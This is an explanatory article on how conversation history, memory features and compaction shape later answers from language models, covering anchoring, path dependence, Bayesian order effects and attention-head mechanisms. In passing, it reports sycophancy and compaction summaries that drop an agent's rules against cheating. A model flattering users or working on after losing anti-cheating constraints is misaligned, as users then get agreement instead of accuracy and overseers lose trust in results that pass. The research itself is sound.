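# How long conversations with language models constrain later reasoning

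## How a conversation becomes input to the next reply

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and a conversation with one can last a hundred messages or more. As it goes on, the user and the model settle on names for things, adopt provisional answers and leave more assumptions unstated. Software feeds the conversation back to the model as input for each new reply, so an early guess can narrow later answers without anyone intending it. Researchers study this effect under several names, including anchoring (a later judgement stays too close to an earlier one) and context pollution (errors or habits of style in earlier replies spread into later ones).

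### Between two messages

A model's knowledge from training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls this parametric memory. Chatting does not change the weights, so anything the model uses from the conversation must be supplied as input again for every reply. Developers reach a model through an API, an interface by which one program calls another. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes Claude's as stateless: the application sends the full history with each request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise calls its text requests "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to keep the conversation on their own servers, so that the application needs to send only the newest message. The model still has to process the whole conversation, and OpenAI bills every earlier token (a word or piece of a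 word) in a stored conversation as input again.

The conversation history is everything earlier in the conversation that the model receives again when it writes its next reply. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, writes the whole input at turn t as

C_t = (u_1, r_1, ..., r_(t-1), u_t)

where each u is a message from the user and each r a reply from the model. At turn 20, then, the input holds twenty user messages and nineteen replies. The model writes the new reply one token at a time. If w_1, w_2 and so on are the tokens of that reply, the model picks the k-th according to the probabilities

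p(w_k | C_t, w_1, ..., w_(k-1))

which depend on the whole input and on the part of the reply that already exists. Once the reply is complete and the user has answered it, the next input is C_(t+1) = (C_t, r_t, u_(t+1)). The model's latest output has become part of its input.

The model literally continues the text it is given. In one example from Anthropic's documentation, the application asks which of three Latin names means "ant" and starts the reply with "The answer is (". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then adds the letter C. An application can also insert whole replies that the model never wrote, and the model has no separate record of what it wrote to check them against.

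Each message carries a label for its sender, so the model can tell the user's words from its own, but no label distinguishes checked facts from guesses. Şenol gives the example of a user who reports that 40 crates of a part have arrived at a warehouse and asks, one message later, how many crates the warehouse now holds. The input contains the earlier deliveries and every total the model gave along the way, in Şenol's words "right or wrong and unflagged either way". A wrong total from turn 4 therefore reappears at turn 8 as one more statement about the stock. Hedges such as "perhaps" also remain in the input, but later messages need not repeat them.

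Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and later inputs may not include that reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the API strips the reasoning of earlier turns from the input on older Claude models and keeps it by default on most newer ones. When the API strips it, the next input includes the conclusion but not the alternatives the model weighed, unless the reply mentioned them.

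### Why applications keep the history

Some user messages make sense only with the conversation history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. After a chat assistant supplied some references, the user replied, "The second one is not working". People also state preferences once and expect them to hold, and they bring unfinished work. A common pattern in these conversations is a user who reports, round after round, what is still wrong with a piece of code.

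Huang and colleagues had a language model sort user messages from the middle of such conversations. It judged 36.4% of them answerable from the current message alone, which leaves a majority that depend on something earlier. When the researchers deleted the whole history and gave four models only the current message, the quality of the replies, as graded by GPT-5, fell substantially. An application can remove less, for instance by leaving out only the model's own earlier replies, but it has to keep some of the history.

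The same conversation history can both help and mislead the model. In one of the real conversations, a user asked for code built on UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map, and three turns later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming an alternative method. "Instead" makes sense only with the earlier request. But when the input also included the model's own previous reply, the model carried a setting over from the UMAP code into the new code, where it caused a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. One example is little evidence of how often this happens.

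### What else reaches the model

The formula for C_t includes only the messages exchanged, but real inputs contain more. All of it must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Anthropic compares the window to a "working memory" and counts the reply being generated as part of it. Most of the company's recent models have a window of one million tokens, and its other models have a window of 200,000.

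A system prompt usually comes first, containing the developer's instructions, which the user may never see. The input also includes any documents and images the user has attached, descriptions of the tools the model may call, and the results of those calls, such as search results or program output. On several recent Claude models, a developer can add further system instructions partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the original ones.

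The input can also include memory from earlier sessions. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of this memory. Saved memories, introduced in 2024, work like notes. A user can ask ChatGPT to remember a trip in July, for example. Since April 2025, a background process has also combined material from many chats without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a stronger version of that process in 2026, gives the example of a user who described their underwater camera in one chat and can later ask in a new one what to buy for "my photography setup".

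So C_1 can contain much more than u_1. A person who opens a new chat to start fresh may carry over an old assumption and have difficulty noticing it. OpenAI cautions that the memory summary it shows users may omit details the system can draw on, and that the sources listed under a reply may omit factors that shaped it. Separately, OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to train and improve its models if the user leaves a setting on, but this does not change the weights between messages.

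### When the history outgrows the window

Long conversations eventually exceed the amount of text a model can take as input. A chat interface can then drop the oldest messages first, which removes facts from the start of the conversation but keeps the conclusions drawn from them. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how developers can also set rules to clear old tool results and old reasoning. The most common solution in agents (programs in which a model works through a long task with tools) is compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary.

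The model usually writes that summary itself. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the software typically waits until the window is 90 to 95% full, asks the model to summarise its work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. Some systems keep the last few turns word for word, an option described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. Compaction reduces the number of tokens by 90 to 99%, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). Users cannot always inspect the result. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, warns users after compaction that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

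Summarizing a conversation unavoidably loses some information, as *KVMem* (2026) explains. If two histories differ in one detail but yield the same summary, a model that has only the summary gets identical input in both cases, so it cannot recover the difference, however capable it is. Whether the detail matters may become clear only many turns later.

Hedges are among the small details that matter most for later reasoning. Suppose someone discussing a damp ceiling says, "The leak is possibly coming from the upstairs shower." A summary might shorten this to "Leak comes from upstairs shower," which keeps the topic but drops "possibly," so a reader cannot tell that the shower was a guess.

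Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, measured how often a model drops a qualifier but keeps the claim when summarising in limited space. The test used sixty claims, each with a bracketed qualifier such as "(unconfirmed)". At one setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to compress eight notes into 25 words. It kept the qualifier 21% of the time, stored the claim as bare fact 28% of the time and otherwise dropped the claim altogether. This is a single-author preprint, the same model graded the results, and 25 words is a very tight limit. An earlier trial with one short note and ample room lost nothing. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary summary drops a hedge, but they do show that a summariser short of space may drop the qualifier and keep the claim.

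Losing a word like "probably" from a remembered remark matters because models respond to it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) had five models decide on requests using one remembered remark about a person's role, which was false. All five acted on the remark when it was stated flatly. When it contained "probably", two models disregarded it and the other three acted on it at most about half as often. Kwon also fed constructed conversations to two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. When a casual early remark had gone out of date and nobody in the conversation had corrected it, both products stored it as a settled fact in all four test sessions. These scenarios are small and hand-built, so which phrasing models acted on more often is more informative than the exact rates.

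Instructions to the summariser can help preserve a tentative guess or cause it to be lost. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a prompt with instructions to include only what is certain and leave out anything uncertain or unconfirmed. A model that follows these instructions faithfully will delete "possibly the shower" from the record, while one that follows them carelessly may record the shower as certain. *SAM* (2026) uses a prompt with instructions to distinguish clearly between confirmed findings and tentative inferences, which allows the summary to include the guess and mark it as tentative.

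Summaries can also gain content. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 require decisions or next steps, so the summariser has to interpret as well as record. They then examined 26,881 summary entries that one such system produced on simulated app tasks. They found no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary for 17.9% of all entries and 67.7% of open to-dos. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as a to-do to send the film list, and the agent sent every title it had, including ones the friend had not asked for.

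An automated judge sorted the entries, and Min and Chen treat their percentages as upper bounds. Entries that repeat the user's request also count as unsourced, which inflates the figure for to-dos. The failed runs provide stronger evidence. In 29 of 35, the action that went wrong carried out a specific summary entry, and the tool outputs supported only four of those 29 entries. We can't tell from failures alone how often an agent follows an unsupported entry without failing.

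How much harm compaction does depends on what the model can look up again. In Salle and colleagues' tests on long research and programming tasks, the scores of two models with million-token windows barely changed when compaction came earlier and more often. But on two programming tasks whose prompt set out three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The agent could reread its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The same is usually true of what people say in ordinary conversations. If the owner of the damp ceiling said at turn 2 that the shower was only a suspicion, and the summary leaves that out, the model usually has no file to check.

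### An invented case

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a model why repeat orders have fallen. At turn 3, the model suggests that customers may be tired of the shop's emails. The owner likes this explanation and calls it "email fatigue". Neither checks whether more customers have unsubscribed or fewer are opening the emails. But the phrase is handy, so both keep using it, and by turn 8 they treat email fatigue as the cause. They spend the following turns on a lighter mailing schedule, new subject lines and a plan for winning customers back.

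At turn 20 the owner mentions in passing that delivery times doubled in the month when orders fell.

The whole conversation still fits in the window, so C_20 contains the original "may be" from turn 3. It also contains a dozen or more messages that take email fatigue for granted, many of them written by the model, and a single sentence about deliveries. If the application had compacted the conversation at turn 15, the "may be" might be gone. The late deliveries don't settle why orders fell, since customers can dislike both late parcels and frequent emails. But they are the first evidence that ties a possible cause to the month of the fall, and someone who read about them alongside the original question would surely want to look into them. The model's next reply could reopen the question of why orders fell, or it could fit the late deliveries into the plan for fewer emails.

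## When earlier conversation informs reasoning and when it constrains it

In the invented shop conversation, the owner tells the model at turn 20 that delivery times doubled in the month when repeat orders fell. In a second conversation, the owner could report the same facts but mention the deliveries at turn 2, before anyone has used the phrase "email fatigue". If the model blames the emails in the first conversation and the deliveries in the second, the facts can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both.

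This is path dependence. Let x be the question the model has to answer now, y a possible answer, and c and c' two conversation histories that carry the same evidence about x. The model's answer is path-dependent if, for some y,

p(y | x, c) ≠ p(y | x, c')

The definition compares probabilities because chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. A researcher has to read the probabilities directly or estimate them by sampling many replies from each history. Anchoring is one form of path dependence.

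Evidence here means anything that bears on whether y is true, such as a sales figure, a courier's records or a correct calculation. A guess the model made from the owner's facts adds no evidence beyond those facts, however often it appears in the conversation.

### The Bayesian standard

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival.

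Suppose that either slow deliveries (D) or tiresome emails caused the fall in orders, and that the two start out equally likely. Evidence A is a rise in unsubscribes, three times as probable if the emails are to blame. Evidence B is the doubling of delivery times in that month, six times as probable if the deliveries are to blame. The odds on deliveries are then

A first: 1 × 1/3 × 6 = 2

B first: 1 × 6 × 1/3 = 2

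Both orders end at odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Halfway through, the probability for deliveries is 25% after A alone and 86% after B alone. So a model that favours the emails at turn 8 may be reasoning well, provided it reaches 67% for deliveries once it has both pieces of evidence.

The two pieces of evidence may also be connected, since late parcels could themselves make customers unsubscribe. The second likelihood ratio then has to take the first piece into account, but the order still makes no difference, because both routes compute the probability of A and B together:

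P(A | D) × P(B | D, A) = P(A, B | D) = P(B | D) × P(A | D, B)

Philosophers call this property the commutativity of evidence. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, gives the example of a dogmatist who has no opinion on some question and consults two equally reliable authorities, who disagree. The dogmatist adopts the first authority's view and dismisses the second authority's testimony as misleading. The dogmatist's final belief then depends on which authority was consulted first, and that may depend only on whose office was closer.

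People can violate commutativity without being stubborn. According to *The commutativity of evidence*, someone who adjusts to one dissenting peer after another can reach a different result depending on whom they meet first. Suppose someone gives a claim a 50% probability and moves halfway towards each peer's estimate. If they meet a peer at 90% and then one at 10%, they move to 70% and then 40%. If they meet the same peers in the opposite order, they move to 30% and then 60%, because the last peer has too much influence in both cases.

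Language models can err in the same direction. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured how much weight models keep on their initial preferences after a message proposes an answer. Bayes' theorem requires a weight of 1, but on arithmetic problems all nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. A weight of 0.5 means taking the square root of the existing odds before multiplying in the new evidence. In the shop example, that would put deliveries at 78% if the unsubscribes came first and at 45% if the deliveries came first. This calculation is only an illustration because the weights come from responses to single messages, but Kawada and Kellis also found order effects when they supplied evidence in sequence. Path dependence therefore includes giving too much weight to the latest message as well as to the first answer.

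### Other reasons for a changed answer

An answer can also change because the facts have changed. If the courier's delays end at turn 12, the model should stop warning about them. To check that it has updated, a researcher can put only the current facts into a fresh conversation and compare the answers. If they differ, outdated information is still affecting the answer in the long conversation.

Whether a model depends more on an old fact or its replacement can change with the number of turns since the update. In *Lost with a Map* (2026), the experimenters replaced a fact partway through a conversation, then hid either the old or the new mention and measured how far the relative probability of the two values moved. Immediately after the update, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the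 old one. Because the experiment measured the influence of each mention, it does not show that these models went back to giving the old value.

Forgetting means that the fact no longer reaches the model or that the model cannot find it. The simplest check is to copy the conversation and ask the model for the fact in the copy. If the model reports the delivery times correctly but still blames the emails, and would not have blamed them in the other conversation, forgetting is a poor explanation.

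In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) also distinguish forgetting from early commitment. They gave two Gemini models ambiguous requests and clarified them a turn later. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the clarification 93.5% of the time but revised their work accordingly only 86.4% of the time. In writing tasks, they revised more often (94.3%) than they acknowledged the clarification (84.0%), so acknowledgement is an imperfect sign of what a model has retained.

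Models may also lose accuracy just because the input has grown long. To rule this out, a researcher can compare two histories of equal length that contain the same text in different orders. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a test that placed one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten snippets and filled the other places with the same neutral text in the same order. In four model configurations, including both modes of Qwen3, the evidence changed the model's stated probability more when it came first than it did on average in the later positions. Length cannot explain this difference, because all four inputs contained the same text.

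Sycophancy, which means putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy, is a response to something the user has said. A researcher can test for it by changing only the opinion the user expresses and keeping the facts and the model's replies fixed. To test the effect of the model's own earlier replies, the researcher can change only those replies and keep every user message fixed.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, ran that reverse test on 22 models whose weights are public. The user asks a yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport. Armstrong inserts "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer, and the user then asks a different question about chess. The two conversations differ in a single token. Armstrong defines the coupling between the questions as

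κ = ℓ(q2 | Yes) − ℓ(q2 | No)

where ℓ(q2) is the logarithm of the odds that the model answers "yes" to the second question. A coupling of zero would mean that the inserted answer made no difference. Across 3,600 pairs of questions, the inserted answer shifted later answers in every model, though nobody had asked the model to be consistent and the user had expressed no view. For longer conversations, researchers can similarly remove or replace the model's earlier replies.

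### Is path dependence a defect?

The case against path dependence rests on three premises:

1. The same evidence should support the same conclusion.
2. Conversations with the same evidence reach different conclusions.
3. Nothing the user wanted or agreed to explains the difference.

If all three hold for a conversation, the model has let something irrelevant decide its answer.

Permissivists reject the first premise. They hold that two rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and *Plausible Permissivism* argues that the usual objections either misunderstand this view or beg the question. If permissivists are right, a model might reasonably blame the emails in one conversation and the deliveries in the other. But if the evidence permits both answers, presenting either cause as settled is overconfident, and the model should say that the other answer is also reasonable.

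Order and wording can also be informative. A patient who starts with chest pain and mentions a sore knee on the way out has given the doctor a hint about which is worse. Likewise, the shop owner may mention the deliveries in passing because the owner has reason to think they are unimportant. We can account for this in Bayes' theorem by treating the order as further evidence, but then the two conversations no longer contain the same evidence. An experimenter can remove the cue by shuffling the facts at random and telling the model that the order is random.

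Armstrong's experiment has a similar complication. Its main version uses a system prompt that has the model answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. If that imaginary adult has just said that chess is a sport, it makes sense to use that answer to predict the next one. Armstrong also ran the test with an ordinary assistant prompt, where the inserted answer gives no information about an imaginary respondent.

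Early opinions can lead to new evidence. Kelly notes that people scrutinise an argument more closely when they already disbelieve its conclusion, and so are more likely to find its flaws. Suppose the model doubts the delivery explanation, checks the courier's records and finds that someone entered the dates wrongly. The other conversation lacks that evidence, so different conclusions are justified in the two conversations. The first premise holds despite these objections, but two conversations that look alike may contain different evidence.

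Lin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the second premise. They measured the models' success rates on the same tasks when given in full, with the clarification first, and with the ambiguous request first.

| Version of the task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

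The last two rows contain equivalent information, yet success differs by 7.2 points for one model and 9.7 for the other. The dialogues were short and the clarification was recent and explicit, so the effect does not require a long history. Lin and colleagues caution that a bias towards recent messages may contribute. Such a bias would itself be a form of path dependence under the definition above, so their caution is more about what causes the effect than whether it exists. A more serious weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the answers, including its own.

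*Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a conventional statistical method that estimates an unknown function from a set of measurements. Each received the same observations in different orders. The order could change the language model's final results but never changed the Gaussian process's final state.

Training can reduce this sensitivity. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes models trained further to imitate an assistant that follows Bayes' theorem. Their performance did not depend on the order of the evidence when it was shuffled within the first four rounds. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable models generally revised their probabilities more coherently, although that study did not test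 order. The second premise is therefore true of some models on some tasks, but language models do not have to behave this way. It is much less certain how often the premise holds in ordinary conversations of a hundred messages, because these experiments use short or artificial inputs.

The third premise holds in Lin and colleagues' experiment by design, since the scripted user explicitly corrects the earlier interpretation. Real users, however, often want an earlier assumption to stand. In *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, Larson complains about models that keep reopening what the conversation has already established. When a physician says that a biopsy confirmed a skin cancer, the useful next question is how to treat it, not whether there was a diagnosis. Larson offers an opinion without data, but a model that reopened every premise at every turn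 would be useless for long work.

Consistency also helps people plan. *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (Bratman, 1999) argues that people with limited time, who need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions, rely on earlier plans to narrow their options. If the shop's staff have already arranged their work around a lighter mailing schedule, the owner has a good reason not to change the schedule after every passing remark. But the schedule is not evidence that emails caused the fall in orders.

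### Accepting a premise and believing it

Philosophers distinguish accepting a premise from believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes acceptance as ending inquiry and acting as though the matter were settled. Acceptance is more voluntary than belief and more closely tied to a particular action. Someone about to climb a ladder may believe it is stable but not accept this until they have tested it, because a fall would be serious. A scientist may accept a theory as a basis for research without believing it is literally true. In either case, new evidence or new risks can reopen the question.

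Bratman adds that acceptance depends on context. The shop owner could reasonably accept the email explanation when planning this month's newsletter, where a mistake would do little harm, and refuse to accept it when deciding whether to keep the courier.

The distinction applies to language models whether or not they have beliefs, as two example requests show. A user who asks "How likely is it that emails caused the fall?" wants a probability, and only evidence should change the answer. A user who asks "Assuming that emails caused the fall, what should the next newsletter look like?" wants to know what follows from a premise, which the user is free to choose. Path dependence is a defect when agreement or repetition changes the answer to the first request.

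The model should keep using a definition agreed earlier in the conversation. Suppose the owner and the model define a "repeat order" as a second purchase within 90 days, but in another conversation they choose 180 days and so count more repeat orders. Neither count is wrong, because a definition sets what a term means and sales data can't disprove it. The model should still point out when a definition suits the question poorly, such as 90 days for a product that lasts six months.

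A premise adopted for a thought experiment applies only within that experiment. If a business owner writes "suppose we had no competitors", the model should reason from that premise during the exercise and drop it when the owner asks for a real sales forecast. Bratman distinguishes this kind of supposition from acceptance, which guides what people do.

When an earlier design choice is costly to reverse, whether it should affect the model's answer depends on what the user asks. Suppose a shop moved 20,000 customer addresses to a new mailing system at turn 10, and at turn 15 the owner hears of a better one. If the owner asks what to do next, the model may be right to advise staying put, even if it would advise a shop that has not yet moved to choose the better system. The cost of moving again is relevant evidence for that decision, but the money already spent is not a reason to stay. If the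 owner asks only which system is better, the answer should be the same for both shops.

Nobody tested the email explanation, so continuing to rely on it is a defect in the reasoning. The owner liked the idea and both the owner and the model kept using it, but neither asked to assume it for the sake of argument. Even if they had accepted it to finish the mailing plan, the delivery times would be a reason to reconsider it. The model should return to the question of what caused the fall, and it can leave the mailing schedule in place while the owner checks.

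### Why turns are not independent observations

Measuring path dependence takes many observations, and a long conversation provides fewer independent ones than it has replies, because each reply has the earlier ones in its input and the user's messages respond to them. If the model blames the emails in 17 consecutive replies, this is probably one repeated error rather than 17 separate ones.

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured how much difference this makes. Autocorrelation is the tendency of a measurement at one turn to resemble the same measurement at the previous turn. If ρ is that correlation and n is the number of turns, the number of effectively independent observations is approximately

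n_eff = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With 200 turns and a correlation of 0.8, the number of effective observations is 200 × 0.2 / 1.8, or about 22. Schessl gives the example of a weak correlation, 0.15, between a measurement and a label on each turn. Treating the 200 turns as independent gives a p-value of 0.034, which most researchers would call statistically significant. With 22 effective observations, the p-value is 0.51, so the association could easily be chance.

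The formula uses only the link between neighbouring turns. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) offers some support for this simplification. It found that a behaviour at the immediately preceding turn predicted the same behaviour at the current turn far better than its occurrence at earlier turns did. Running totals and rolling averages include values from further back, so the formula may correct them too little. Schessl therefore added a second check, repeatedly drawing whole conversations at random from the collection and recalculating the association each time.

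Schessl applied both corrections to 202 conversations containing 11,639 pairs of user messages and replies. Of 81 associations that looked significant when all the turns were pooled, 34 (42%) were no longer significant after the corrections. Some of those 34 may still be real, because failing a stricter test does not prove that an effect is absent. In a separate replication test on 50 conversations set aside in advance, 25 of 44 associations that had passed the corrections appeared again (57%), compared with 9 of 30 that had failed (30%).

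The 42% figure is a poor guide to other studies. Only five German-speaking users produced the conversations, and a language model assigned the labels. The corrections also treat each conversation as independent, although conversations by the same person may well be similar. Other studies often don't correct for dependence at all. Schessl looked at about 30 recent papers that report statistics on individual turns and found that 26 made no correction for dependence between turns.

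Autocorrelation alone does not show path dependence, since a run of wrong answers may only mean that the user stayed on a hard topic. A researcher can test for path dependence by randomly assigning each conversation to one of two orders of the same evidence and scoring it once, at the end. Forty conversations of 50 turns then provide 40 observations instead of 2,000.

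## How earlier text acts inside the model

A randomised comparison of two conversation histories can show that an earlier passage changed an answer, but not how. Researchers with access to a model's weights can trace part of the mechanism, and they have two explanations. One is that words become more likely simply because they have already appeared. The other is that the model infers from the conversation what kind of text it is continuing and produces more of the same kind.

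### Attention

A model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from one position in the text to another. The model then uses the resulting vectors to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a model that should continue with "Berlin" gives a much smaller probability to "Bonn" and an even smaller one to "Paris".

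Each layer contains several attention heads. At position i, a head gives a weight a_ij to every position j up to and including i, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights:

output_i = a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + ... + a_ii v_i

The weights sum to 1, and v_j is the information the head takes from position j. Training determines which positions get the most weight. In "The courier lost the parcel because its label had come off", a head processing "its" might give most of the weight to "parcel". The model adds the output of every head to the vector at position i, so the vector for the latest word accumulates information from the words before it.

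After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token, called a logit, and the logits into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(ℓ_w) / Σ_v exp(ℓ_v)

Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7 if the other logits stay the same. That raises a token from 50% to 73%, but a token at 0.1% only reaches about 0.3%. Earlier text that shifts a logit by a fixed amount therefore changes the token's probability most when that probability is near 50%.

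In the shop conversation, attention can carry information from any earlier mention of "email fatigue" into the vector that determines the next word at turn 20. It can also carry information from the "may be" in turn 3, but it could give that phrase little weight compared with a dozen later messages that contain no hedge.

### Copying a sequence and favouring a word

Some attention heads, called induction heads, copy sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Olsson and colleagues described these heads in 2022. The effect extends to nonsense. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that contains "Category 40 ids node struction". When "Category 40 ids node" appears again, the model predicts "struction".

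Contextual entrainment is the raised probability a model gives to words that have already appeared in its context. It does not need a repeated sequence to set it off. To measure it, Niu and colleagues gave a model the same question with and without a short text in front, and compared the logits of a word w from that text:

Δ(w) = ℓ(w | text, question) − ℓ(w | question)

The questions came from a collection of facts sorted by type, such as countries and their capitals. One question was "What color are mangoes on the inside?", with "orange" as the correct answer. The table gives averages over all types for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta with public weights.

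| Text before the question | Change in logit of the word from the text | Probability of that word | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related ("On the inside, bananas are white.") | +4.08 | 0.48% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Unrelated ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa.") | +4.92 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| One random word ("Promotion") | +4.01 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

The random word provides the clearest evidence. In the related text, "are" comes just before "white", and the prompt ends with "They are", so an induction head could contribute to the rise. "Promotion" appears alone, with no earlier sequence to match, and is unrelated to mangoes, yet its probability rises about tenfold. Niu and colleagues found the same effect in all five models they tested, including one trained to follow instructions. But the probability is still only 0.35%, so a stray word will rarely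 become the answer.

The related text also made the correct answer more probable. When asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model favoured words such as "love" and "football", but after a sentence saying that Russia's primary language is Russian, it favoured "Spanish". The earlier sentence showed which sense of "language" applied. Preventing a model from responding to earlier text at all would therefore remove useful hints too.

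The strength of entrainment depends on what the earlier text means as well as which words it contains. Niu and colleagues put either "Japan is in Asia" or "Japan is in Africa" in front of a question about where Greece is. The false sentence raised the logit of "Africa" more than the true one raised the logit of "Asia".

### From words to sentences

People rarely worry that a chat model will repeat one word. They worry that it will repeat a claim. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement to whole sentences and tested 26 models from seven families. They put a sentence such as "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?", and measured how much more probable that same sentence became as a reply. For a sentence c of n tokens and a question q, the measure is

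E = (1/n) Σ_i [log p(c_i | c, q, c_1 ... c_(i−1)) − log p(c_i | q, c_1 ... c_(i−1))]

In six closely examined models, E averaged 2.02 on factual questions, which means each token of the sentence became about 7.5 times as probable on average.

This measure combines the effects of entrainment and sequence copying. To score the last word of "Paris is part of France.", the researchers supply "Paris is part of" as the beginning of the reply. The prompt already contains those words followed by "France", so an induction head would make "France" more likely. The score therefore measures how strongly a model favours a sentence already in its prompt, but not how much each process contributes.

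Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned one has had further training to respond to requests, as chat assistants have. Averaging their results by type of model gives:

| Text before the question | Accuracy, base models | Accuracy, instruction-tuned models |
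|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 80.3% |
| True statement about something else | 35.6% | 76.2% |
| False statement about the thing in question | 29.9% | 63.0% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 67.3% | 72.3% |

The instruction-tuned models lost about 4 points after a true but irrelevant sentence and about 17 after a false, relevant one. Entrainment may not explain all of the larger loss. A model given the sentence "Tokyo is part of France" may treat it as a premise the user wants it to accept, as in a puzzle or a story.

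The last row, where the earlier text is the model's own answer, is closest to a conversation. Liu and Chu conclude that accuracy falls even in this case, but almost all of the average fall comes from the instruction-tuned Gemma, which dropped from 80.8% to 53.2%. Accuracy in the other five models changed by between −4.0 and +2.1 points, with slight improvements in four. For most of these models, having their own answer to a factual question in the context did little harm to accuracy. The models may still have repeated wrong answers, because repeating a mistake leaves accuracy unchanged.

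To test opinions, Liu and Chu used 130 items from the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each prompt gave an opinion on one item, such as whether the speaker would want immigrants as neighbours, then asked about another, such as how important family is. When a model had originally answered on the opposing side of an item, its answer stayed on that side in only 54.9% of cases after a supporting opinion on another item. When it had originally answered on the supporting side, its answer stayed there in 73.4% of cases after an opposing opinion. Many answers changed even when the opinion in the prompt was on the same side as the original answer. Liu and Chu determined the side automatically, by checking which of two prepared statements the answer resembled more, so some of these changes may be only in wording.

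### Switching heads off

If particular heads cause entrainment, removing their output should reduce it. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, too many to test every combination. Niu and colleagues instead attached a switch to each head and set all the switches at once using gradient descent, the method used to train the models. The search rewarded a wide gap between the logits of the correct answer and the distracting word, and penalised switching off many heads.

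For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. The researchers then put "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" before a question about the capital of Nigeria. With all heads on, "Berlin" was the second most probable next token and "Moscow" the fourth. With the 36 heads off, the two words fell to 53rd and 68th. Across all the test questions about capitals, the distracting word ranked 1,757th on average without the distracting text, 38th with it, and 1,290th with it and the heads off. Turning off the heads lowered accuracy in correcting spelling and translating words by at most 3 points.

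The 36 heads are not a fixed part of the model with a single function. Different types of fact required between 30 and 110 heads. When Niu and colleagues repeated the search five times for capital cities, they obtained sets of 60 to 96 heads, and any two sets shared only 32% to 55% of their combined heads, so several different sets can evidently do the job. Switching heads off also more than undid the effect of the distracting text, widening the gap between the correct and distracting logits to 13.2, compared with 10.8 when the model had never seen the text. The search selected for a wide gap, so it may have picked some heads that help wrong answers in general.

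Liu and Chu found a more general set of heads by keeping only those that their searches had switched off for at least 8 of 16 types of fact. These made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. Switching them off reduced sentence-level entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 2.01.

Switching off the shared heads halved entrainment but recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. In this test, a true statement about something else lowered the six models' average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%, and switching off the heads raised it to only 64.5%. This suggests that the earlier sentence also affected answers in other ways.

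### Context as evidence about the text

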